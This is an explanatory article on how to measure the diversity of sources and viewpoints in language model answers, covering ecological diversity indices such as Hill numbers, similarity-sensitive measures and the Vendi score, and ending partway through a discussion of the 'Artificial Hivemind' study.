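# Measuring the diversity of viewpoints and sources in language model outputs

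## What does it mean for an AI answer to be diverse?

Language models, the programs that generate text for assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions that people used to take to a search engine or a newspaper. Researchers and regulators therefore want to know how many sources the answers draw on, and how many of the competing positions on a disputed question they include. There is no agreed measure. Researchers have borrowed diversity indices from ecology, concentration measures from economics and pluralism scores from media policy, but to use any of them, they must first decide what to count and over how many answers.

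Answers can be accurate without being diverse. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models kept returning Euclid's. That proof is correct, but a student who asked again would not have learned a different one.

### How one prompt yields many answers

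At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. One unusual pick near the beginning can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt can produce different text each time.

A setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across the candidates. To get the probabilities at temperature T, raise each original probability to the power 1/T and rescale so that they sum to one. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, but Kirsten and colleagues found that more randomness alone did little to widen the range of answers. Some developers also no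 longer let users control temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that the model ignores.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" to 15 models from three companies, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in 13% to 19% of answers (an answer could offer more than one comparison). A long tail of rarer comparisons included 23 that appeared in fewer than seven answers each.

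An AI search system, a language model that searches the web and answers in its own words, adds another stage. According to OpenAI's *Web search* guide for developers, the model sends search queries, may open a page or look for a passage within it, and then writes an answer with links. A page the system fetched is a retrieved source, and a page it shows to the user as a reference is a cited source. The two lists differ, and developers label them differently. In xAI's *Citations* documentation, for example, "All Citations" means every web address the system came across, whether or not the answer refers to it.

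The pages a system draws on can differ greatly from the pages it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models drew on ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers and fetched no pages in 34%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the two lists matched almost perfectly, probably because its logs left out pages that the model read but didn't cite. Those models are now old, and in *Answer Bubbles* (2026), GPT with web search cited at least one source for 97% of queries, with a median of three. But citations still depend on each system's own search and attribution choices, as *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) points out. A citation count therefore measures only the sources the system displayed, which may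 be far fewer than the sources that shaped the answer.

### Sources, claims and viewpoints

A source is the outlet, website or document that an answer draws on. Researchers usually count sources by web domain. A claim is a single statement about the world, taken from a longer answer. A viewpoint is a position on a disputed question that an identifiable group of people holds.

An answer can easily cite many sources without presenting many viewpoints. Suppose someone asks whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. One assistant cites six newspapers that all ran the same news agency report on one study. Another relies on a single encyclopedia article that lays out what employers, unions and rival camps of economists think. The second answer would score lower on a count of sources but higher on a count of viewpoints.

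Two teams can start from the same text and count almost entirely different material. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies simulated opinion, uses a language model to extract opinions from each answer and discards factual statements, procedural advice and hedging. A team interested in claims would keep the factual statements and might well drop the opinions.

Kirsten and colleagues make a related distinction between who is represented in the answers and what knowledge the answers offer. If three groups each know several things, a system that passes on one item from each represents the groups equally but leaves out most of what they know. Conversely, several proofs of one theorem can add to a reader's knowledge without representing any group.

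### One answer, many answers, many models

Per-answer diversity is the diversity within a single answer, while pooled diversity is the diversity of many answers taken together. Suppose 100 people ask whether the minimum wage should rise. One system gives everyone both the case for a rise and the case against. Another gives 50 people only the case for and the other 50 only the case against. The two systems have the same pooled diversity, because both viewpoints appear equally often, but each user of the second system has read only one side.

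Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers about metaphors for time from 15 models. Of these answers, 132 offered several metaphors, and they were concentrated in five of the models. Of the 37 different metaphors in the whole pool, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. Most of the pool's variety therefore came from a minority of answers that each contained several metaphors.

A pool can also span several models, but they may all say much the same thing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 50 answers from each of 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each question. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this figure has no baseline, which is fair, since nobody knows how a panel of human writers would score. *Sixteen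 models, fewer than two voices* (2026) instead compares answers from many models with repeated answers from one. Sixteen models wrote assessments of psychotherapy cases, and on a score that discounts similar texts, their combined output counted as 1.69 distinct assessments, compared with 1.43 for a single model asked repeatedly.

The way a model is prompted also affects how diverse its answers are. Kirsten and colleagues asked models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist, and in ten tries got between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Asking for several people at once, or for alternatives in follow-up turns, produced more names from the same number of responses. A diversity score therefore depends on both the model and the prompting method, and a low score under ordinary prompting does not show that the model lacks knowledge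 of other answers.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Even after items are sorted into categories, "diversity" can refer to several properties. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) examined ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields and found the same three properties in each.

- **Variety** is the number of categories. Answers that cite eight outlets have more variety than answers that cite four. The plain count is also called richness.
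- **Balance** is how evenly the items are spread over the categories. Four outlets with 25 citations each are better balanced than four with 97, 1, 1 and 1.
- **Disparity** is how different the categories are from one another. Four business dailies are less disparate than a business daily, a union newsletter, a medical journal and a statistics office.

Stirling holds that each property is necessary for diversity but none is sufficient. A community of twenty beetle species has more variety but is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that takes 90% from one of three very different resources has more disparity but may be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones.

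Variety and balance also depend on a prior judgement about disparity. "Renewable energy" can be counted as one category or split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and several others. Similarly, bbc.com and bbc.co.uk are two sources if you count domains but one if you count publishers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Stirling's properties apply to any collection of things. For viewpoints, *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

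An *Overton* pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a requested perspective, such as that of a religious tradition or a school of economics. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of a country favours compulsory voting, about 60% of the model's answers favour it.

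A model can have one of these kinds of pluralism and lack another. Distributional pluralism is a property of a whole pool of answers, each of which may be one-sided. An Overton pluralistic model that always sets out both sides of compulsory voting never gives the plain yes or no that a survey respondent would. Steerability can't be measured from default answers, so a test has to request each perspective by name.

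Each kind also requires someone to make a difficult choice. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, where an answer presents a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one. Steering requires deciding which perspectives are acceptable, and broad labels can encourage stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, which is not obvious for a general assistant with users all over the world. Researchers have since built scores for how much of a set of viewpoints an answer covers, but someone still has to decide who chooses the set.

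### Why want diversity, and why the reason matters

One argument for diverse answers is that citizens deliberate better when they meet a range of ideas, as Sorensen and colleagues write. Another is that, in fairness, a system that serves everybody should not speak for only some people. A third is that diversity preserves knowledge. Defenders of endangered languages and cultures argue that each loss leaves humanity with less shared knowledge for meeting new challenges. Kirsten and colleagues cite work in philosophy of science on a similar danger, that a community may settle on an inferior theory if it converges too quickly.

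The philosopher Sarkar (2010), in *Diversity*, examined arguments for diversity in ecology, conservation, culture and economics and found no justification that holds in all of them. He considered the cultural arguments plausible but lacking in detailed case studies. He also warned against endorsing diversity without qualification. If a society counts as diverse when its people are spread evenly across wealth classes, the most diverse society has as many people in dire poverty as in the middle class.

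More practically, he argues that the goal limits which measure to use. Suppose a conservation agency can protect two of three habitats. A and B are both rich in species but share most of them, while C has few species, all found nowhere else. Choosing the habitats with the most species would select A and B, but if the agency wants to save as many species as possible, it should protect C and one of the others.

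The lesson carries over to AI answers fairly directly. Someone who cares about informed citizens should look at viewpoints inside single answers, because that is what a citizen reads. Fair representation calls for a comparison with a real population, which no count of viewpoints can replace. And anyone worried about the stock of knowledge should pool answers across many models and give weight to rare claims, since those are the ones that might disappear. (Whether the diversity of claims is in fact falling is an empirical question, and studies disagree.)

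Researchers in natural language processing seldom reason this way. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 308 papers from the field's main archive with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, published between 2019 and mid-2024, and annotated the 269 that were relevant. Only 188 of these measured diversity. They used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes one name covered two measures. For example, "dist-n" is the number of different word sequences in some papers, and that number divided by the length of the text in others. The most common measures were plain counts of categories (78 papers) and average distances between items (52). Only three papers used a pure measure of balance. Most papers assumed that diversity is good, and few explained why they had chosen their measure.

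### Two assistants

We can compare the measures using a made-up case in which two assistants answer the same questions about the news and each gives 100 citations in total.

| | Outlets cited | How the 100 citations fall |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 | 20 to each outlet |
| Assistant B | 20 | 62 to one outlet, 2 to each of the other 19 |

B has four times the variety of A. A has perfect balance, whereas well over half of B's citations are to a single outlet. Their disparity can't be judged without knowing which outlets they cite. A's five might be sister papers under one owner, and B's other 19 might include local radio stations, trade journals and foreign broadcasters.

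The totals are also pooled across answers, so they don't show what any one reader saw. A might cite all five outlets in every answer, or one outlet per answer and a different one each time. The totals don't measure the diversity of claims or viewpoints either.

People can reasonably disagree about which assistant is more diverse, even when they consider only the citation counts. The answer depends on how much weight B's 19 rarely cited outlets should get. Ecologists use a family of diversity indices, the Hill numbers, with a parameter that sets this weight.

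## How do ecologists' diversity indices work?

An ecologist measuring a forest's diversity counts the trees of each species and converts the counts into shares of the total. The same arithmetic works for any collection of items sorted into types, as Tuomisto (2017) notes in *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*. For the two made-up assistants, the items are citations and the types are outlets. Assistant A's five outlets each have a share of 0.2. Assistant B has one outlet with a share of 0.62, and the other 19 have a share of 0.02 each.

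### Richness, entropy and the Simpson index

Richness is the number of types, so A scores 5 and B scores 20. It ignores the shares, so it can be a poor description. Leinster (2020) gives the example of the great apes in *Entropy and diversity*. There are eight species, but 99.99% of all great apes are human.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It measures how uncertain you would be about the type of an item drawn at random. Multiply each share p by the natural logarithm of p, add up the results and reverse the sign:

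H = −Σ p ln p

For A, this gives ln 5, or 1.61. For B, the main outlet contributes 0.30 and each of the other 19 contributes 0.078, for a total of 1.78.

The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p². It equals the probability that two items drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to the same type. A scores 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and B scores 0.384 + 0.008 = 0.392. Because a higher score means less diversity, ecologists often subtract it from one. The result, the Gini–Simpson index, is the probability that the two items belong to different types: 0.80 for A and 0.61 for B. (It is not the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality.)

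So B is more diverse by richness and by entropy, while A is more diverse by the Simpson index. The scores are also in different units (a number of outlets, an amount of information and a probability), so it's hard to compare how much A and B differ on each.

### Effective numbers and the Hill formula

Converting every index into a number of types, called the effective number, avoids this problem. Jost describes the method in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), an article that shares its title with Leinster's book. A community's effective number is the number of types in an imaginary community that has the same index value but whose types are all equally common.

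A community of D equally common types has an entropy of ln D. B's entropy is 1.78, so its effective number is e to the power 1.78, or about 5.95. By this measure, B is as diverse as an assistant that spreads its citations evenly over about six outlets. The Simpson index of D equally common types is 1/D. B's Simpson index is 0.392, which gives an effective number of 1/0.392, or about 2.55. A cites its five outlets equally often, so its effective number is 5 whichever index we use.

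Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that richness, entropy and the Simpson index all belong to one continuous family. The Hill number of order q is

D(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, every share raised to the power zero is 1, so the sum is the number of types. At q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σ p², which is the inverse of the economists' Herfindahl–Hirschman index when shares are fractions. At q = 1, the exponent is undefined because it divides by zero, but D(q) still has a limit. The logarithm of D(q) is ln(Σ p^q) divided by 1 − q, and both parts go to zero as q approaches 1, so the limit of the logarithm is the ratio of their derivatives at q = 1. That ratio is −Σ p ln p, which is the entropy H, so D(1) = exp(H). As q grows without limit, D(q) approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which for B is 1/0.62, or about 1.61.

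Tuomisto explains the formula in a way that makes the role of q easier to see. Go through B's 100 citations and write down, for each one, the share of the outlet it belongs to. The list contains 0.62 sixty-two times and 0.02 thirty-eight times. Now average the list and take the reciprocal. The order q determines which kind of average to use:

| Order | Kind of average | Average share | Effective number of outlets |
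|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | harmonic mean | 0.05 | 20 |
| q = 1 | geometric mean | 0.168 | 5.95 |
| q = 2 | arithmetic mean | 0.392 | 2.55 |
| q without limit | maximum | 0.62 | 1.61 |

Small values pull a harmonic mean down sharply but barely affect an arithmetic mean that also includes much larger values. B's 19 minor outlets therefore matter a lot at low orders but very little at high ones. At q = 1, each outlet counts exactly in proportion to its share, which is why Jost regards this order as the natural default.

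### Why raw entropy misleads

Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but its entropy is only a third higher (4 rather than 3, using logarithms to base 2). In another of his examples, entropy falls from 4.5 to 4.1 after a treatment (using natural logarithms). The effective number of species drops by a third, from 90 to 60, though a researcher might consider the change in entropy small.

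The Gini–Simpson index can hide even larger losses. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, retell another example of Jost's, in which a continent loses half of its 30 million equally common species. The entropy falls from 17.2 to 16.5, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.99999997 to 0.99999993. The Hill numbers fall from 30 million to 15 million. (Newman and Peres-Neto write that the order-2 number stays at 1, but this is a slip. When species are equally common, it halves like the others.)

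Hill numbers behave this way because they obey the replication principle. If you split every type into two equal halves and count each half as a separate type, the diversity doubles, however uneven the shares were. This is because each term p^q in the sum becomes two terms of (p/2)^q, so the sum is multiplied by 2^(1−q), and raising that to the power 1/(1−q) gives 2. Diversity also doubles when you pool two equally large collections that have the same pattern of shares but no types in common.

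For this reason, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses the order-1 Hill number to measure the diversity of claims in model answers. Richness would have ignored how often each claim appeared, and entropy's logarithmic scale would have ruled out meaningful comparisons between models. With an effective number, calling one model twice as diverse as another has a definite meaning. In the example of the two assistants, B's entropy is 11% higher than A's, but its effective number of outlets at the same order is 19% higher.

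### When the ranking depends on q

Converting the indices puts them in the same units, but they can still rank A and B differently. B's diversity is four times A's at q = 0 but about a third of A's as q grows without limit. The usual remedy is to report a diversity profile, which is the Hill number at a range of orders, normally plotted as a curve.

| Order q | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | without limit |
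|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Assistant B | 20 | 12.1 | 5.95 | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.61 |

A's profile is flat because its shares are equal. B's profile starts high and falls steeply, which is typical of a collection with one dominant type and many rare ones. The two profiles cross at an order q of about 1.13. If one profile were higher at every q, we could call that assistant more diverse without qualification. Since they cross, we have to give the value of q with any ranking.

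Data cannot settle which order is right. Newman and Peres-Neto imagine a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species and the other has a more even mix, so their profiles cross. The biologist has to decide how much rare species matter, and Newman and Peres-Neto argue that this is a value judgement rather than a scientific finding. Measuring the diversity of citations requires a similar judgement. The left end of the profile matters more if the worry is that small outlets will disappear from AI answers altogether, and the right end if it is that one publisher supplies most of what people read. A researcher who reports only one order makes this choice for the reader, perhaps without noticing.

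A single effective number can also conceal very different patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the order-1 number for their metaphors about time. It was 6.23 across all the answers, but only 1.86 among those that committed to a single metaphor. Of these single-metaphor answers, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over many other comparisons. Two equally popular metaphors would have a similar order-1 number, 2. A profile would distinguish the two cases, because two equally popular metaphors would score 2 at every order, whereas the score here falls to 1/0.851, or about 1.18, at infinite order.

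### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

So far, we have treated each assistant as a single pool of citations. Ecologists often sample several sites in a region, and since Whittaker introduced the terms in 1960 they have distinguished alpha, beta and gamma diversity. Alpha diversity is the average diversity within a site, and gamma diversity is the diversity of all the sites pooled together. Beta diversity is gamma divided by alpha, and it can be read as the effective number of completely distinct sites.

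Suppose two models each spread their citations evenly over five outlets. If they cite the same five, alpha is 5, gamma is 5 and beta is 1, so the second model adds no new sources. If they have no outlets in common, alpha is still 5, but gamma is 10 and beta is 2. If they share three outlets, the pool contains seven, and beta is 1.4 at order 0 and about 1.32 at order 1. Order 1 gives more weight to the three shared outlets because each has twice the share of the pooled citations that each of the other outlets has.

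If we treat each answer as a site, the same calculation separates per-answer diversity from pooled diversity. In the earlier minimum-wage example, one system gives every user both sides of the debate, and the other gives half its users one side and half the other. Gamma is 2 viewpoints for both systems. Alpha is 2 and beta is 1 for the first system, while alpha is 1 and beta is 2 for the second.

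Averaging the effective numbers directly gives the wrong alpha. Suppose two models produce the same number of citations, but one cites a single outlet and the other cites five different ones evenly. The simple average of 1 and 5 is 3. Gamma at order 1 is 4.47, so beta would be 1.49, when it should be 2 because the models share no outlets. Jost instead averages the entropies and then converts the result to an effective number, much as a statistician averages variances before taking a square root. This gives an alpha of 2.24 and a beta of exactly 2. For orders other than 0 and 1, ecologists still dispute how to define alpha when sites differ in size, and Tuomisto points out that under Jost's definition alpha can then exceed gamma. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the same number of citations from each model.

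Raw indices are particularly misleading here. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 entirely different ones in Indonesia. The average site contains half of the pooled diversity, so alpha divided by gamma should be 0.5. The ratio is 0.85 with raw entropies and 0.99 with the Gini–Simpson index, which makes the sites look almost identical. He found the same distortion in a sample of 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest. The Gini–Simpson ratio was 0.95, but it fell to 0.59 after conversion to effective numbers, not far above the 0.5 that two completely distinct communities would give.

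Whether human or model text appears richer can depend on whether the models are compared individually or together. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions by six models from 2023. The journalists used roughly twice as many different dictionary entries as any one model. But a sample from the six models' pooled text contained 2,398 entries that the journalists lacked, while the journalists used 1,721 that the sample lacked. Both comparisons measure richness, but the first takes one model at a time and the second combines all six. The human text also came from many journalists, so the first comparison sets the alpha diversity of models against the gamma diversity of a newsroom.

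### From "nonconcept" to Hill numbers, and the remaining dispute

By 1971 ecologists had so many diversity indices that Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, proposed giving up the term "species diversity". In his view, it now conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Two indices could rank the same communities in opposite orders, and his colleagues had ignored this. He thought there would never be an objective way to weigh richness against evenness, so every index would rest on somebody's intuition.

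Hurlbert, one of the sharpest critics of diversity indices, wanted ecologists to measure properties with a plain biological meaning. One was the probability that two individuals that meet belong to different species, which is the Gini–Simpson index with a small correction. Another was the number of species to expect in a sample of a given size, which is the basis of rarefaction. He also suggested converting the first measure into a number of equally common species, if only to express it in familiar units. That number is the Hill number of order 2, which became part of the eventual solution.

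Hill's article followed two years later, but for a long time many ecologists treated his numbers as just another index. Jost revived them in 2006, calling them "true diversities" and arguing that the older indices measure something else, such as uncertainty. According to Estève and colleagues, a growing consensus has since formed around Hill numbers, after a debate about how a good measure should behave when a population splits in two, when two dissimilar communities merge, or when a common species gains at the expense of a rare one. Leinster later proved that, among measures that use only the shares, Hill numbers are the only ones with a certain set of natural properties.

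That theorem will only persuade people who accept the properties, and some ecologists don't. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, object to the linear scale of Hill numbers, which rise by 1 with each added species when all species are equally common. They argue that in many ecological processes, such as a community's response to disturbance, a sixth species makes more difference than a 501st. Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index reflect this. When there are already S equally common species, one more raises entropy by about 1/S and the Gini–Simpson index by about 1/S². Hurlbert had noticed the same flattening in his encounter measure, which gives communities of 2, 10 and 100 equally common species scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. He took this as a sign that the later additions change little for an animal living there.

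The objection has some force for AI answers, because a reader probably gains more from a second outlet than from a fiftieth. But it concerns the value of diversity, which an effective number doesn't have to measure. It seems clearer to report the effective number of outlets and argue separately about how much each extra one helps than to build diminishing returns into an index, where few readers will notice them.

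### Viewpoints are not species

All of these measures start from a finished list of types. Biologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, and Tuomisto remarks that a "lumper" and a "splitter" will rarely report the same richness for the same data. But biologists can examine more specimens or compare DNA when they disagree. The viewpoints in a debate don't come sorted into types, so an analyst has to decide whether "raise the minimum wage" is one position or several.

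A closer comparison is with microbes, most of which nobody has classified. Leinster describes how researchers studying gut bacteria use software to group DNA sequences into artificial, species-like units, with clustering methods he calls "somewhat arbitrary". Wright and colleagues group claims in a similar way. They put two claims together if a language model trained to detect implication classifies each as implying the other, and then break up the larger groups. When they checked the result with another model, it classified about 14% of the similar claims left outside a group as belonging in it. Such errors count one claim as two, which raises the effective number.

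The replication principle is useful for comparing forests, but it is a weakness here because an analyst can double every score by splitting every viewpoint in half. Splitting only some viewpoints can even reverse a ranking. Suppose half of system X's answers support a higher minimum wage and half oppose it, while 80% of system Y's answers support it and 20% oppose it. At order 1, X has 2 effective viewpoints and Y has 1.65. Suppose the analyst then divides the supporters into four camps by their main reason, and the four are equally common in each system. With the same answers, X's score rises to 4 and Y's rises to 5, because Y's answers now fall evenly into five categories. Some newer measures reduce the problem by giving less weight to categories that resemble each other, but someone has to judge how similar the categories are.

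Researchers should at least choose the categories before they see the results and use the same ones for every system. Tuomisto asks the same of ecologists, because a survey that identifies trees by species can't be compared with one that identifies them only by genus.

The analyst must also choose how to measure abundance. A forest's diversity comes out differently if the ecologist weighs the wood instead of counting the trunks, and an answer's diversity will differ if we count the words that rely on each source instead of the links to it. Neither method necessarily captures influence. Hurlbert gives the example of the fungus that causes chestnut blight, which makes up a tiny part of eastern US forests but has transformed them. Similarly, an answer may cite a statistics office only once but take from it the figure the rest of the answer depends on.

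## How can a measure allow for some views being closer than others?

A Hill number treats any two categories as completely different. Two local newspapers that print the same agency reports count as two outlets, just as a trade union's newsletter and an employers' journal do. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), write that non-specialists are amazed to learn that, by ecologists' usual indices, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. In Stirling's terms, the indices measure variety and balance but not disparity.

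To include disparity, the analyst has to supply a similarity for every pair of categories, as well as each category's share. Similarity ranges from 0 for two categories with nothing in common to 1 for two that are identical.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

The best-known of the older measures that use such data is the quadratic entropy that C. R. Rao published in 1982. Draw two items at random, putting the first back before the second draw, and note how dissimilar their categories are. Rao's entropy is the average dissimilarity you would find over many draws:

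Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of categories, and d is the dissimilarity of each pair, which is one minus their similarity. If every pair of different categories has a dissimilarity of 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains that Hill numbers measure how evenly items are spread over labels, while Rao's entropy measures how widely they are spread in a space of dissimilarities.

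Suppose the five outlets that assistant A cites are sister papers, each pair with a similarity of 0.8. Two random citations go to different outlets with a probability of 0.8, and different outlets have a dissimilarity of 0.2. Q is therefore 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, whereas the Gini–Simpson index was 0.80.

Many language researchers use a close relative of Rao's entropy without using the name. The average distance between items, one of the most common measures in the survey by Estève and colleagues, is Rao's entropy with every item treated as its own category, except that Rao's version can pair an item with itself. Both measures level off near 1 as diversity rises, as the Gini–Simpson index does.

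### The Leinster–Cobbold measures

Leinster and Cobbold turned this idea into a family of effective numbers. To calculate a Hill number, you can write down the share of each citation's outlet, average the list and take the reciprocal. Leinster and Cobbold change only what goes on the list. Instead of an outlet's own share, write down the shares of all outlets, each multiplied by its similarity to the outlet in question, and add them up. They call this total the outlet's "ordinariness". With Z for the table of similarities, the formula is

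D(q) = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

If different outlets have nothing in common, an outlet's ordinariness is its share, and the formula gives the standard Hill number. At order 2, the formula equals 1/(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's entropy, so it converts Q into an effective number of outlets.

Each of A's outlets has an ordinariness of 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.84. Because all five are equally ordinary, A's diversity is the reciprocal, about 1.19, at every order. A's five outlets now count as barely more than one. Leinster later proved that any symmetric table of similarities has a maximum diversity, which is the same at every order. For these five outlets the maximum is 1.19, so A could raise its score only by citing other outlets.

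Accounting for similarity can change the ranking of the two assistants. Suppose any two of assistant B's 20 outlets have a similarity of only 0.2. B's effective number at order 2 falls from 2.55 to 1.95, but A's falls from 5 to 1.19, so B now ranks as more diverse.

Accounting for similarity also reduces the problem of splitting categories. In the earlier minimum-wage example, splitting the supporters into four camps put system Y ahead of system X. If the four camps have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0 to the opponents, X is ahead again, scoring 2.17 at order 1 to Y's 1.88. But if the analyst sets the similarity between camps below about 0.37, Y still comes out ahead.

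The formula even works without categories. Leinster and Cobbold recommend using it this way for microbes, because biologists can compare two specimens without agreeing on what a species is. An analyst can similarly treat every answer as its own category and rely on the similarities between answers.

### The Vendi score

Machine-learning researchers have another way to do this, the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, based on ecology and quantum physics. Arrange the similarities between n answers in an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. Then find the table's eigenvalues. For a suitable similarity function, none of them is negative and they add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares and convert their entropy to an effective number:

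Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Roughly, each eigenvalue λ measures how much of the collection lies along one independent direction. Identical answers all lie along the same direction, so one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If n answers have nothing in common, there are n eigenvalues of 1/n and the score is n.

For A's five outlets, one eigenvalue is 0.84, which reflects what they have in common, and the other four are 0.04 each. This gives a Vendi score of 1.94, whereas the Leinster–Cobbold number was 1.19, although both are effective numbers based on the same similarities. The two measures differ even at the same order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, and A's score at order 2 is 1.40. This version squares the similarities, so a similarity of 0.8 counts as only 0.64. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

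Friedman and Dieng argue that their Vendi score can also distinguish between sets of sources that are equally diverse by the other measures. Suppose one assistant cites left-wing British papers and right-wing American papers equally often. Another divides its citations equally among left-wing British, right-wing British, left-wing American and right-wing American papers. Two papers have a similarity of 1 if they match in both country and politics, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. The average similarity is 0.5 for both assistants, so Rao's entropy is the same, and the Leinster–Cobbold number is 2 at every order. The Vendi score is 2 for the first assistant and 2.83 for the second, because the politics of the papers the second cites doesn't depend on their country.

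The extra sensitivity takes more computation. The amount generally grows with the cube of the number of answers, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), although there are shortcuts for some kinds of similarity. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

### Where the similarities come from

All of these formulas leave the choice of similarities to the analyst, and it can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose an assistant cites a broadsheet and a tabloid equally often, and the same company owns both. The similarities in this table are invented, but each basis is a reasonable one:

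| Basis | What the analyst compares | Similarity | Effective number of outlets (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Audience slant | The politics of the two readerships | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| Human coding | Trained readers' ratings of the coverage | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Text embeddings | Numerical summaries of the articles | 0.7 | 1.18 |
| Ownership | Whether one company owns both | 1 | 1 |

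Someone worried about the power of media owners has good reason to use the last row, but someone studying political balance would probably prefer audience slant or human coding.

The raw data are often distances, which have no upper limit. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) and Leinster and Cobbold both give the usual conversion, similarity = e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a constant that the analyst has to choose because the distances don't determine it. For five equally common outlets at a distance of 1 from one another, the effective number is 1.17 if u is 0.2, 2.02 if u is 1, and 4.17 if u is 3.

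Large studies of AI answers mostly rely on embeddings because nobody can rate the similarity of millions of pairs of answers by hand. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. We can think of the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

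Texts can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, style or vocabulary, even if their viewpoints differ. "The minimum wage should rise" and "The minimum wage should not rise" are opposite positions but may well have similar embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of diversity in content. It still did worse than human raters, and worse again when differences in wording could not help it. They add that no one has repeated such a test with current embedding models, real users' prompts and many answers to each prompt.

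### The Artificial Hivemind

The most prominent claim based on embedding similarity comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for slogans, stories and advice. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of those answers.

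The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat themselves and also independently converge on similar ideas, and warned that this could make human thought more uniform.

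The main illustration was a map of answers to a request for a metaphor about time. It seemed to show two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence in September 2026. They analysed answers they had collected from 15 mostly newer models and answers Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

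### Two clusters or one dominant metaphor?

Jiang and colleagues had drawn the map by flattening the embeddings to the two dimensions along which the answers varied most. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation in the original models' answers about time. They then looked for clusters without flattening the embeddings. In their new answers on 12 topics, one method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another found 6 to 17, and a third found 4 to 23.

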